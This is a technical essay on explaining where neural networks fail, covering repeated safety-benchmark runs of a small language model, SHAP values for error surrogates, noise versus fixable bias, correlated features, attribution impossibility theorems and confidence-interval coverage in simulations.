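A few runs per prompt are enough to estimate the average failure rate, but they are a weak test of any single prompt. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing five runs in a row. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, first 5 times and then 150 times each. The overall rate of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in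 the first five runs, 16.0% failed at least once in the longer test. That share was 40.8% among the tenth of these prompts that an XGBoost model scored as riskiest. The XGBoost model's only inputs were the results of the first five runs and the prompts' text features and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). Since these prompts all had the same results in the first five runs, the text features and embeddings must have helped predict which ones would fail later.

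Rerunning the model measures only the variation between runs. Consistent mistakes by the judge and wrong reference answers add to the stable differences. If the network is deterministic, the random part of its error comes from the outcomes it is trying to predict.

### Hard inputs and faulty networks

Suppose a network predicts a quantity that varies randomly around a true mean. The variance is 4 for inputs with rare words and 1 for inputs with common words, and the two kinds are equally frequent. The network predicts the true mean for every input, which minimizes expected squared error.

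Suppose a network cannot improve because its remaining errors come entirely from noise, and its expected squared error is 4 on rare inputs and 1 on common ones. Applying SHAP to an accurate surrogate then gives rarity a value of +1.5 on rare inputs and −1.5 on common ones, and gives every other property zero. Rarity therefore tops the ranking even though the network has no error left to fix. It also ranks first under absolute error if the noise follows a normal distribution, because the average absolute errors are about 1.6 on rare inputs and 0.8 on common ones.

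Noise can also mask a real defect. Suppose a second network always predicts 1 above the true mean on common inputs and exactly the true mean on rare ones. Its expected squared error is the noise variance plus the square of its bias (its prediction minus the true mean). Because SHAP is linear, the SHAP values split into the same two parts.

| | Common words | Rare words | SHAP value of rarity for a rare input |
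|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1 | 4 | +1.5 |
| Squared bias | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Expected squared error | 2 | 4 | +1.0 |

Rarity again ranks first, and errors are larger on the rare inputs, but all the fixable error is on the common ones. Collecting more examples with rare words would therefore not reduce the network's error.

Separating noise in the outcome from the network's own error takes information that the error record doesn't contain. The analyst can estimate the noise variance from repeated measurements of the outcome for the same input, such as several human ratings of one essay, and subtract it before fitting the surrogate. In this example, signed error would also reveal the defect, because it averages 1 on common inputs and 0 on rare ones, but it would miss a defect that pushes some predictions up and others down. The analyst can also train a better network. If its error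 on rare inputs is lower, the old error was not all noise. If the error stays the same, it may still come from a fault that both networks share.

### What errors reveal about how a network works

An accurate surrogate and a good noise estimate would show where a network fails, but not how it works. For example, a network whose output is always 1 too high and one whose output is always 1 too low have the same absolute error on every input, so they get identical error rankings even though they compute different functions.

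Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, found a less extreme version in real networks. They combined four types of network with three optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training, and trained each of the 12 combinations 13 times to forecast how much the share prices of S&P 500 companies would fluctuate the next day. On 564,795 held-out observations, the average normalized squared errors ranged only from 0.5747 to 0.5905, and 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations showed no statistically significant difference. This doesn't prove that the errors were equal, and when the researchers tested for equivalence directly, 45 pairs passed with a tolerance of 0.010 and none with a tolerance of 0.001.

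The predictions differed much more than the errors. In a further test, pairs of networks started from the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order, so only the optimizer differed. In 11 of 12 comparisons, their predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those from repeated runs of either optimizer. The gap between predictions was 5.0% to 16.7% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. SHAP values for the networks themselves also differed. LSTMs trained with the Adam optimizer depended mostly on the most recent days, while those trained with Muon depended more on the middle of the 100-day history.

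The study compared average errors and fitted no error surrogates, so two of these networks could still fail on different kinds of days and get different error rankings. Share prices are also very noisy, and a linear regression did about as well as the networks (0.5751), so many functions could fit equally well. Fewer might do so on cleaner tasks. But the result does show that equal accuracy is not enough to infer that two networks work alike.

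A surrogate fitted to the network's outputs gets closer to its behaviour. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, built such surrogates for networks that grade school essays. They used about 12,700 responses to each of three writing tasks and trained six DeBERTa language models, one for each trait on each task. The two traits were Expression and Conventions (grammar and mechanics). Each surrogate predicted one model's scores from 61 measured features of the text, and they checked how well it reproduced those scores before reading any SHAP values.

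Hemenway and Wolfe tried four approaches. Three condensed the features into a few summary scores for a linear regression, and the fourth gave all 61 features to a random forest.

| Approach | R² across the six models |
|---|---|
| Predefined groups of features | 0.33–0.57 |
| Clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
| Statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81–0.95 |

The random forest did best for every model, even though the comparison put it at a disadvantage because only its figures come from held-out responses. SHAP ranked "cohesion strength" first in all six surrogates. This feature combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. For each writing task, the two traits shared 75% to 90% of their top 20 features.

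Features that one of the researchers had matched to the scoring guide in advance made up 90% to 95% of the importance among the top 15 features for Expression, but only 12% to 18% for Conventions. The networks may have graded grammar partly by general signs of good writing. However, the grammar features were crude and the matching may have been incomplete, either of which could also explain the low share. Because the study's results don't distinguish between these explanations, Hemenway and Wolfe treat the figure as a reason to investigate further and limit their conclusions to how the scores behave, not how DeBERTa produces them.

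Their order of work is right, but even these high R² values are too low for the 4ε bound. With an R² of 0.95, the surrogate typically misses by 22% of the standard deviation of the scores, and with an R² of 0.81, by 44%. Since ε is at least as large as the typical miss, 4ε is at least 0.9 standard deviations in the first case and 1.7 in the second. A feature that determined the score by itself would have a mean absolute SHAP value of at most one standard deviation. In practice, the bound will almost never guarantee a ranking, so evidence for one has to come from refitting the surrogate or from simulations in which the true ranking is known.

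### Setting a number and changing an input

Marginal SHAP has a causal interpretation that is easy to apply too broadly. The intervention in Janzing and colleagues' argument changes the program's inputs but not the object those inputs describe. They point out that this assumes nothing about causes in the outside world.

With an error surrogate, the intervention consists of changing the word count from 50 to 400 in the surrogate's input and reading the new predicted error. This doesn't lengthen any question or run the network. If the network fails on long questions because of an unmeasured property they share, the surrogate's predicted error will still rise with the word count, but padding a real question may not change the network's error.

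Lengthening a real question can change its other properties, for instance by adding rare words. Marginal SHAP leaves out such indirect effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that, for linear models, marginal SHAP agrees with a version of SHAP based on real-world interventions when two properties are correlated because of a common cause, but not when one property influences the other. So even with a perfect surrogate of the expected error, marginal SHAP would credit length with only its direct effect, whereas someone editing prompts would see the total effect.

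*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. It describes marginal SHAP as true to the model and conditional SHAP as true to the data. These descriptions can mislead in error analysis, because "the model" here is the surrogate, and neither version is true to the network. If the surrogate ignores rarity, marginal SHAP correctly gives rarity zero, but the network may still fail because of rare words, as it could with surrogate A. Conditional SHAP would give rarity some credit there, but it would also do so if rare words were harmless and merely common in long texts.

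### What a single SHAP value leaves open

Shortening a question may not reduce the error, even when length has a positive SHAP value. Two invented surrogates that use only word count show why. The example has four equally common question lengths.

| Predicted error at | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words | 400 words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate P | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Surrogate Q | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

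At 200 words, length has a SHAP value of +1 in both surrogates, P and Q. But adding 100 words lowers the predicted error by 2 in P and raises it by 1 in Q.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem affects any attribution method that is complete (also called efficient) and linear, meaning that features with separate, additive effects get the same attributions as they would alone. SHAP is both. A user might look at one feature's attribution for one input to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds near that input, such as "rising" and "falling". No decision rule can guarantee rates of correct answers in the two cases that add up to more than 100%, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof constructs pairs of models that behave differently near the input but are adjusted elsewhere so that their attributions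 match.

The theorem assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain those pairs, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it an unsurprising result about highly non-linear models, which is a little unfair because Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple curves of the form *a*xⁿ − x. When *a* was drawn at random, the sign of the SHAP value disagreed with the slope more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several standard data sets and changed one feature of a test example by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to chance at predicting whether the output would rise or fall. The gradient, which is the slope at the input, could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did better on images.

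The impossibility theorem limits an error ranking less than its name suggests. Mean absolute SHAP doesn't measure direction, and the theorem assumes the user sees the attribution for only one input. A dependence plot shows the SHAP values for all the inputs, which would distinguish P from Q. Tree ensembles also predict in steps, which violates the theorem's formal assumption of straight-line pieces, although P and Q show that the same problem arises with steps. The theorem does undermine any statement of the form "this question failed because it was long, so shorten it".

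Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the feature changed. This takes seconds with a surrogate, but it only shows how the surrogate responds. To learn about the network, someone has to change the question it was given and run it again.

### Loss attribution

SAGE, a loss-based method related to SHAP, needs no error surrogate. Its value function measures how much the network's own average loss drops when a group of its inputs becomes known. *iSAGE* (2023) explains that the SAGE values add up to the network's total improvement over always predicting the average.

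The two methods can produce opposite rankings from the same network. Suppose the network predicts the true mean everywhere, and this mean is +2 for long texts and −2 for short ones. Both lengths are equally common, and length is unrelated to rarity. The noise variance is 4 for rare words and 1 for common ones, averaging 2.5. Without the length as an input, the network's best prediction would be 0, giving an average squared error of 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. With the length, the error falls to 2.5.

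| | SAGE value | Mean absolute SHAP in the error surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 | 0 |
| Rarity | 0 | 1.5 |

Both lists are correct, but anyone who reads the error ranking as a list of what the network relies on would get this case backwards.

SAGE can also use either marginal or conditional averages. Covert and colleagues defined it with conditional averages, but according to *iSAGE* their algorithm assumes that the inputs are independent, which gives marginal ones. The difference matters when inputs are related. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can assign importance to an input that the network doesn't use because it correlates with one that the network does use. In the example, a conditional version would give rarity a positive value if long texts tended to have rare words.

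*Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns against using such global scores to choose which inputs to keep, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. Rarity's SAGE value of zero does mean that removing rarity would not change this network's predictions. But a network that also had to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction would need rarity as well as length, because the noise variance depends on rarity.

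## What correlated properties do to the ranking

Many measurable properties of an input are correlated. A long text has more words, characters and sentences than a short one, so all three counts measure nearly the same thing. This can distort a ranking in three ways. Properties that are nearly copies of each other can split the credit for one influence. A property that the surrogate ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the surrogate uses. Chance differences in how the surrogate is fitted can also decide which of two similar properties ranks higher.

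Each effect is easiest to see with a linear surrogate. Suppose every property has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the properties are jointly normal. The marginal SHAP value of a property is then its weight times its value. Mean absolute SHAP is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the SHAP values, so both rank the properties in the same order. The examples below use standard deviations because they are easier to calculate.

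### One influence under two names

Suppose the surrogate predicts, relative to the average error:

0.5 × word count + 0.5 × character count + 0.7 × rarity

Word count and character count correlate at 0.95, and rarity is independent of both.

| | Standard deviation of SHAP values |
|---|---|
| Word count | 0.50 |
| Character count | 0.50 |
| Rarity | 0.70 |
| Word and character count together | 0.99 |

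The last figure, 0.99, is the square root of the sum's variance, which is 0.5² + 0.5² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975. Length therefore affects the predicted error more than rarity does, even though rarity ranks first among single properties. Measuring length in more ways makes this worse, since ten near-copies sharing the same total weight would each have a standard deviation of only 0.1.

Near-copies can also rank too high. Suppose the surrogate gives character count a weight of 1 and word count a weight of −1. Each property's SHAP values have a standard deviation of 1, which ranks both above rarity. The sum of the two has a standard deviation of only 0.32, because they nearly cancel in every text. This sum roughly tracks word length, since a text with many characters for its word count has long words. To measure a group, the analyst should therefore add up its members' signed SHAP values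 for each input before taking absolute values. Here that gives a mean of 0.25, whereas adding the two properties' mean absolute values would wrongly give 1.6.

### Credit for a property the surrogate ignores

Suppose the surrogate's prediction is simply x₁, the word count. A second property, x₂, is the number of paragraphs, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the word count. Marginal SHAP gives x₁ all the credit and x₂ none.

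Conditional SHAP accounts for the correlation between paragraph count and word count. If both are standardized and normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the expected word count for a given paragraph count is 0.8 times that count.

| Known properties | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0.8·x₂ |
| Both | x₁ |

The paragraph count adds 0.8·x₂ when it comes first and nothing when it comes after the word count, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.4·x₂. The word count adds x₁ when it comes first and x₁ − 0.8·x₂ when it comes second. Its SHAP value is therefore x₁ − 0.4·x₂, which has a variance of 1 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52. The standard deviations of the SHAP values are 0.72 for the word count and 0.40 for the paragraph count.

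The same steps work for any weights w₁ and w₂ and any correlation ρ:

- Conditional SHAP value of x₁ = w₁x₁ − t
- Conditional SHAP value of x₂ = w₂x₂ + t
- where t = ½ρ(w₁x₂ − w₂x₁)

The first term in each line is the marginal SHAP value, and t is the credit that conditional SHAP transfers between the two properties. If the properties are uncorrelated, t is zero and the marginal and conditional SHAP values are equal.

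The transfer can change the order of other properties too. If the surrogate also used rarity with a weight of 0.8, marginal SHAP would rank the word count above rarity (1.0 against 0.8). Conditional SHAP would rank the word count below rarity (0.72 against 0.8), because it gives some of the word count's credit to a property that the surrogate never uses.

Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal SHAP applies here, since changing the paragraph count doesn't change the surrogate's prediction. The case for conditional SHAP is that the paragraph count alone predicts 64% of the variance in the surrogate's output, which would be useful for flagging difficult texts before anyone counted the words.

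As before, neither version shows which of the two properties causes the network's errors.

### Texts that cannot exist

Marginal SHAP also has a drawback. It fills in absent properties regardless of the known ones, so it may run the surrogate on an impossible text, such as one with 1,000 words and 600 characters. The absent properties stay consistent with each other, since they all come from the same row of data. As Janzing and colleagues explain, only their link to the known properties is broken.

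When two properties have a correlation of 0.95, marginal SHAP often combines values that would rarely occur together. For example, if a text's word count is 2 standard deviations above average, its expected character count is 1.9 standard deviations above average, give or take 0.31. But half of the character counts that marginal SHAP fills in are below average, which puts them at least six times that margin below the expected count.

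A linear surrogate with sensible weights extends its straight line to these cases, which does little harm. A tree ensemble uses whatever leaf the combination falls into, and that leaf may reflect a few odd training rows. Suppose one leaf adds 2 to the predicted error when the word count is above average and the character count is below average, which is true of only about 5% of real texts. The leaf doesn't affect the predicted error for an ordinary text with both counts above average.

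| Known properties | Average contribution of the leaf |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Word count | 1.0 |
| Character count | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

When only the word count is known, marginal SHAP fills in a below-average character count half the time, so the leaf contributes 1.0 on average. Averaged over the two orders in which the counts can be added, the leaf raises the word count's SHAP value by 0.45 and lowers the character count's by 0.55, even though the text never reaches that leaf.

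Permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one property's values worsens predictions, has the same weakness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) cites work by Hooker and colleagues showing that shuffling forces a model to extrapolate beyond its data. Janzing and colleagues can reply that a program has a definite output for any input, however strange, and that this output is part of how the program works. That is a good reply when the program is the object of study, but it is weaker for an error surrogate, because nobody needs to know how a surrogate handles texts that can't exist.

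### How fitting picks a winner

Correlation affects which surrogate the fitting produces, as well as causing splitting and borrowed credit once a surrogate is fitted. Suppose the word and character counts correlate at 0.95, and three surrogates use them differently.

| Surrogate uses | Marginal SHAP: words, characters | Conditional SHAP: words, characters |
|---|---|---|
| Word count only | 1.00, 0 | 0.57, 0.48 |
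| Character count only | 0, 1.00 | 0.48, 0.57 |
| Both, with a weight of 0.5 each | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.52 |

The three sets of predictions are almost the same, yet marginal SHAP gives opposite rankings for the first two surrogates, as it did earlier for surrogates A and B. Conditional SHAP makes the difference much smaller, but the rankings are still opposite.

Boosted trees may be especially prone to favouring one copy. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose that whichever copy the first tree splits on gains a lasting advantage. That tree removes part of the signal the copies share, and each later tree fits only what remains. They suggest that the remainder continues to favour the copy chosen first, so a longer sequence of trees concentrates more of the credit on it.

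A simplified calculation supports only part of this. It uses boosting with straight lines instead of trees and assumes the true error is half word count and half character count. At the start, both properties are equally useful. If the first step fits the word count fully, it gives it a weight of 0.975, and the next step gives the character count only 0.049. Stopping early would leave the word count with almost all the credit. But if each step makes only 10% of the full correction, as is common in boosting, the character count is slightly more useful after the first step, so the second step uses it. Later steps alternate between the two, and their weights remain close.

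Large steps and early stopping can therefore put one copy ahead, but the order of fitting doesn't by itself make the first copy's advantage grow. The calculation also leaves out that real trees make several splits each and often train on random samples of rows and properties. Caraker and colleagues present their mechanism as a hypothesis, and in their simulations the concentration did grow with the number of trees.

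Averaging over many refits would even out the credit among correlated properties, but an even split isn't necessarily correct. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy score for simulated data measures agreement with a chosen target, an even split among correlated properties that contribute equally. If a network's errors depended on word count alone, splitting the credit evenly between word count and character count would be wrong, even if the split were stable across refits.

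### A theorem about unstable rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this instability into a theorem, which concerns three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful to a fitted model if it puts one property above another whenever that model gives the first a larger attribution.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever fitted model the analyst happens to get.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair. (This is unrelated to the efficiency of SHAP values, which some papers also call completeness.)

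The theorem assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, after the common name for many different models fitting the same data about equally well. It requires that, for any two properties in a correlated group, one fitted model gives the first a larger attribution and another gives the second a larger one. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

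The proof is short:

1. Take two such properties, A and B, and suppose that a ranking is faithful, stable and complete.
2. Because it is complete, it puts one above the other, say A above B.
3. Because it is stable, it puts A above B for every fitted model.
4. One fitted model gives B the larger attribution, so faithfulness requires B above A, which is a contradiction.

The proof is valid, but it shows only that one ranking can't match two rankings that disagree. It doesn't use correlation. The interesting part is the assumption that fitted models disagree, and correlation matters only as a reason to expect them to.

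Caraker and colleagues derive the disagreement from symmetry. If swapping A and B does not change the statistics of the data, and the fitting method treats them the same, then for every model that relies more on A, an equally good model relies more on B. Each order is then equally likely, so they claim that ranking a correlated pair is a coin flip.

Real properties are rarely so symmetrical. Word count and character count correlate strongly, but one may predict errors better. If the gap between their attributions is roughly normal over refits, with mean Δ and standard deviation σ, the chance that one refit reverses the usual order is Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a σ of 0.1, that chance is 50% for a mean gap of 0, 16% for 0.1 and 2% for 0.2. Correlation alone therefore does not make a ranking unstable. In a set of loan records that Caraker and colleagues examined,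 age and length of credit history correlated at 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. However, they found unstable pairs in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed.

Rankings from repeated fits can also disagree only if something varies between the fits. If XGBoost uses every row and every property for every tree, it returns the same model, and so the same ranking, for every random seed. That ranking is reproducible but just as arbitrary, since a new sample of data could reverse it.

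### The ratio for boosted trees

The paper also predicts how unequally boosting treats two copies. Its argument is that once the trees have used A, only the part of B that A doesn't predict remains useful, and that part has a variance of 1 − ρ². From this it assumes that, with T trees:

- A gets T / (2 − ρ²) splits
- B gets T(1 − ρ²) / (2 − ρ²) splits

It also assumes that attributions are proportional to split counts. The ratio between the two attributions then equals the ratio between the counts, which is 1 / (1 − ρ²). This is about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

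These assumptions don't describe trained models well. Under them, the two split counts for a pair of copies add up to exactly T. In 100 trees with one split each, a correlation of 0.9 would mean 84 splits for A and 16 for B, leaving none for rarity or any other property. SHAP is also only loosely proportional to split count. The paper measured the mean absolute SHAP per split for each property in a breast cancer data set, which would be the same for every property if proportionality were exact. These figures varied by 35% of their average for single-split trees and 66% for trees of depth 6.

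In the paper's simulations, the predicted ratio of split counts was far from the measured one. At a correlation of 0.9, the measured ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 1.1, but trees of depth 10 had a ratio of 2.2, so something other than correlation must also produce unequal counts.

A correction helps for single-split trees, because one split can't capture all of a property's variance. Splitting a normally distributed property at its average replaces every value with one about 0.8 standard deviations above or below that average, which preserves 2/π, or 64%, of the variance. Putting this share into the formula gives 1 / (1 − 0.64ρ²), or about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 2.0. For depth 3, Caraker and colleagues fit a share of 0.30 to the results without deriving it, and for depth 10 they report no satisfactory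 fit. They describe the ratio as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

They also checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. Their formalization has 305 theorems and 16 axioms, which are statements taken as given. AI agents wrote most of the proofs in a single session, so an automatic check was especially useful, and it found two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms. But Lean only verifies that the conclusions follow from the axioms, not whether the axioms correctly describe how boosted trees divide their splits. The paper includes a small example that satisfies all 14 of the axioms about models and attributions. This shows that those axioms are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that they hold for XGBoost.

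The paper is a preprint by independent researchers. That matters little for the central theorem, since anyone can check its four steps, and its Lean version uses none of the 16 axioms. There is more reason to be cautious about the ratio and about the paper's broader claim that every possible method belongs to one of two families. The proof of that claim covers only methods that return a fixed ranking. An analyst can avoid the dilemma by reporting, for example, that word count ranks above character count in 60% of refits.

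For an error ranking, faithfulness to a particular surrogate is the easiest of the three properties to give up. The surrogate is only a means of studying the network, and another equally good one would serve as well, whereas a bank may have to explain the specific model that rejected a loan. The analyst therefore loses little if word count and character count tie.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to drop one of the correlated properties and refit, as the river-temperature study did when it removed redundant attributes. In the opening example, dropping the character count raises the word count's weight to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975, which ranks it above rarity. The surrogate loses only 1.7% of the variance in its predictions. But the analyst could equally have dropped the word count, so the top-ranked property represents length in general, and which of the two names it carries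 is arbitrary.

Dropping a property can also remove real information. In the example where the surrogate subtracts word count from character count, the difference measures word length. Without the character count, the word count can explain only 2.5% of the variance in that difference. A high correlation between two properties therefore doesn't show that one is redundant.

Principal component analysis replaces the properties with uncorrelated combinations of them. For the two counts, these would be their sum, which measures length, and their difference, which measures something like word length. With dozens of properties, each combination usually mixes many of them and has no obvious meaning, an objection Caraker and colleagues also make. They also warn that removing features changes a model's predictions, though this matters less for a surrogate used only to study errors.

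Grouped attribution keeps all the properties but treats related ones as a single player in the Shapley calculation, so they are always known or unknown together. In the opening example, grouping the character and word counts gives length a standard deviation of 0.99 and ranks it above rarity. Which count the surrogate uses makes little difference, since the group gets 1.00 when the surrogate uses either count alone and 0.99 when it uses both. When both counts are unknown, marginal SHAP takes them from the same text, so it no longer creates texts with fewer characters than words.

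In an additive surrogate, a group's SHAP value is the sum of its members' values, but this can fail when properties interact. Suppose part of the prediction is an interaction among word count, character count and rarity. Ordinary SHAP gives each property a third of that part, so the two counts together get two thirds. If the counts are grouped as a single property, length, they get only half. Adding up ordinary SHAP values may therefore give a different figure from grouping the properties first.

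Owen values, a two-level version of Shapley values, also divide the group's share among its members. The groups join in random order, and all the members of one group join, one at a time, before the next group starts. In the three-way interaction, length gets half and each count gets a quarter. However, the two counts can now join at different times, so under marginal SHAP the calculation again includes impossible texts. The division within the group is also as unstable as before, because it still depends on which copy the surrogate used.

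All grouped methods depend on how someone chooses the groups. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping properties whose absolute correlation exceeds 0.5, but they lowered the threshold to 0.3 for one data set. If A correlates with B and B with C, but A hardly correlates with C, a threshold alone can't determine whether all three belong together. Large groups also have an advantage in the ranking. The combined contribution of ten independent properties with weights of 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.95, so the group would outrank rarity even though each property has less than half of rarity's effect. A ranking of groups should therefore list the members of each group.

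Conditional SHAP avoids impossible combinations and reduces the effect of arbitrary choices in fitting, but it still splits credit between correlated properties. In the opening example, it gives each count 0.52, well below rarity's 0.70. It also introduces borrowed credit. Caraker and colleagues prove that their theorem still applies to conditional SHAP when two properties have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles. Their experiment testing this is weak evidence, though, because it used the SHAP library's interventional mode, which they admit doesn't compute true conditional values.

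Estimating the conditional averages is also difficult. Olsen and colleagues describe a method that fits a separate regression for each subset of known properties, which would mean more than half a million regressions for 19 text properties. A single regression can cover all subsets if it is trained to handle missing values, but it then has a harder function to learn. Another method averages over similar texts in the data. When many properties are known, few texts are similar enough, and loosening the similarity criterion brings in texts that don't match. If the criterion is loose enough to admit every text, the result is marginal SHAP again.

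The last remedy comes from *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026), which distinguishes between choosing which properties to keep and describing which ones carry the predictive signal. For choosing properties, the right measure is what each one adds to all the others. In the opening example, rarity adds 0.49 to the explained variance, but each count adds only 0.024 because either count can stand in for the other. Someone who read these figures as a ranking of influences would conclude that length hardly matters, although the two counts together account for 0.975.

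The method for the second purpose converts the properties into independent coordinates, measures the importance of each coordinate, and distributes that importance among the original properties according to how strongly each responds to the coordinate. For linear, normally distributed data, the result matches a formula Genizi published in 1993.

The borrowed-credit example, with a correlation of 0.8, works out neatly. The two properties can be written in terms of independent coordinates z₁ and z₂:

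- x₁ = 0.894·z₁ + 0.447·z₂
- x₂ = 0.447·z₁ + 0.894·z₂

The surrogate's prediction is x₁, so z₁ accounts for 0.894² = 0.8 of its variance and z₂ for the other 0.2. The word count gets 80% of z₁'s share and 20% of z₂'s, which comes to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the variance. The paragraph count gets the remaining 0.32, even though the surrogate doesn't use it.

In the opening example, each count gets a variance of 0.488 and rarity gets 0.490, compared with 0.25 and 0.49 under marginal SHAP. The method nearly removes the penalty for splitting because it credits each copy with part of the signal the copies share. For the same reason, it also gives credit to an unused property.

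The scores also depend on how the method constructs the independent coordinates. Du and colleagues treat each of the many possible constructions as defining its own version of importance, so a report has to state which construction produced its scores. They want the scores to describe the true relationship between the properties and the outcome, which the fitted model only estimates. That suits error analysis, where the surrogate is of no interest in itself, but a surrogate that predicts the error poorly will still give poor scores.

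## Tests of accuracy and stability: simulations and repeated fits

Researchers can check whether a ranking is accurate only if they know the true ranking, which usually requires simulated data. With real data, they can refit the surrogate and see whether the ranking changes, but that tests only its stability. None of the studies below fitted models to a neural network's errors. Error targets are often noisier than the outcomes these studies predicted, so error rankings may be less stable than the rankings they report.

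### Simulations with a known answer

Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, ran a simple test of mean absolute SHAP on 1,500 simulated cases with ten independent features and three classes. Two planted features had weights of 4 or −4 and interacted, while the other eight had random weights, typically about 1. A decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network classified 89%, 94% and 96% of held-out cases correctly, and the planted features had the largest mean absolute SHAP values in all three models.

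This was an easy test, because the features were uncorrelated and the planted ones had far larger weights. The other eight features, which Lin and Fukuyama call noise, also affected the class, so the simulation doesn't show whether SHAP gives an irrelevant feature a low rank.

When features are correlated, the correct importance values depend on the measure. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, tested a loss-based measure, related to SAGE, that divides the variance of a model's predictions among its features. In one simulation, the model predicted 2x₁ + x₃ and did not use x₂, which had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Gnasso computed conditional and marginal versions of the measure on 60 data sets of 500 rows each.

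| Feature | Conditional: truth | Conditional: average estimate | Marginal: truth | Marginal: average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.72 | 2.77 | 4.00 | 4.01 |
| x₂ (unused) | 1.28 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.00 |
| x₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

x₂ was significant in all 60 data sets with the conditional version and in 5% of them with the marginal version. Each version was accurate on average for what it measures, but would look wrong if compared with the true value of what the other measures. Du and colleagues report that their disentangled scores were also stable in simulations, but that isn't evidence about mean absolute SHAP either.

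### Confidence intervals that miss

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The actual percentage is its coverage. With five independent features and 500 rows, Gnasso's intervals for the conditional measure had coverage of 91% to 96% over 100 simulations. The standard error of each estimate is about 2 percentage points, so these results are consistent with 95% coverage.

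Coverage fell when x₁ and x₂ were correlated.

| Correlation | Coverage for x₁ | Coverage for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

In a further simulation at a correlation of 0.9, coverage for x₁ fell as the sample grew, from 76% with 500 rows to 62% with 1,000 and 46% with 2,000. The estimates got closer to the truth on average, but they varied almost as much from sample to sample (the standard deviation fell only from 0.51 to 0.46). The standard error that the method reported fell much faster, from 0.29 to 0.15, so with 2,000 rows the intervals were narrow and missed the true value more than half the time.

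When features have correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends either giving them one grouped score or using a standard error from the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled rows. That threshold looks too high, since coverage for x₂ had already fallen to 78% at a correlation of 0.6.

The method also needs a model of how the features depend on each other. In another simulation, x₁ and x₂ were most closely related at low values, but the fitted model assumed a symmetrical relation like that of normally distributed variables. Coverage was 80% for x₁ and 88% for x₂. Coverage was also only 85% for one irrelevant, independent feature, so the wrong dependence model may not explain the whole shortfall. Gnasso's coverage simulations used a known prediction formula, so they leave out the uncertainty from fitting a surrogate.

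*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) points out that mean absolute SHAP, though popular, had no method for computing confidence intervals. The paper makes such intervals possible by introducing estimates whose errors approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. According to Gnasso, these estimates use the marginal version of SHAP.

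Random errors in SHAP values don't cancel when the analyst averages absolute values. If a useless property's SHAP values are pure fitting noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean absolute value is about 0.08 instead of 0.

Squared measures have the same problem, but Gnasso has a simple correction for them. Suppose f is a prediction, v is the expected prediction when only some features are known, and v̂ is an estimate of v from B random draws. On average, (f − v̂)² exceeds (f − v)² by the variance of one draw divided by B. Gnasso splits the draws in half to get two independent estimates and multiplies (f − v̂₁) by (f − v̂₂). Because the errors in the two estimates are independent, the product equals (f − v)² on average. Absolute values have no equally simple correction.

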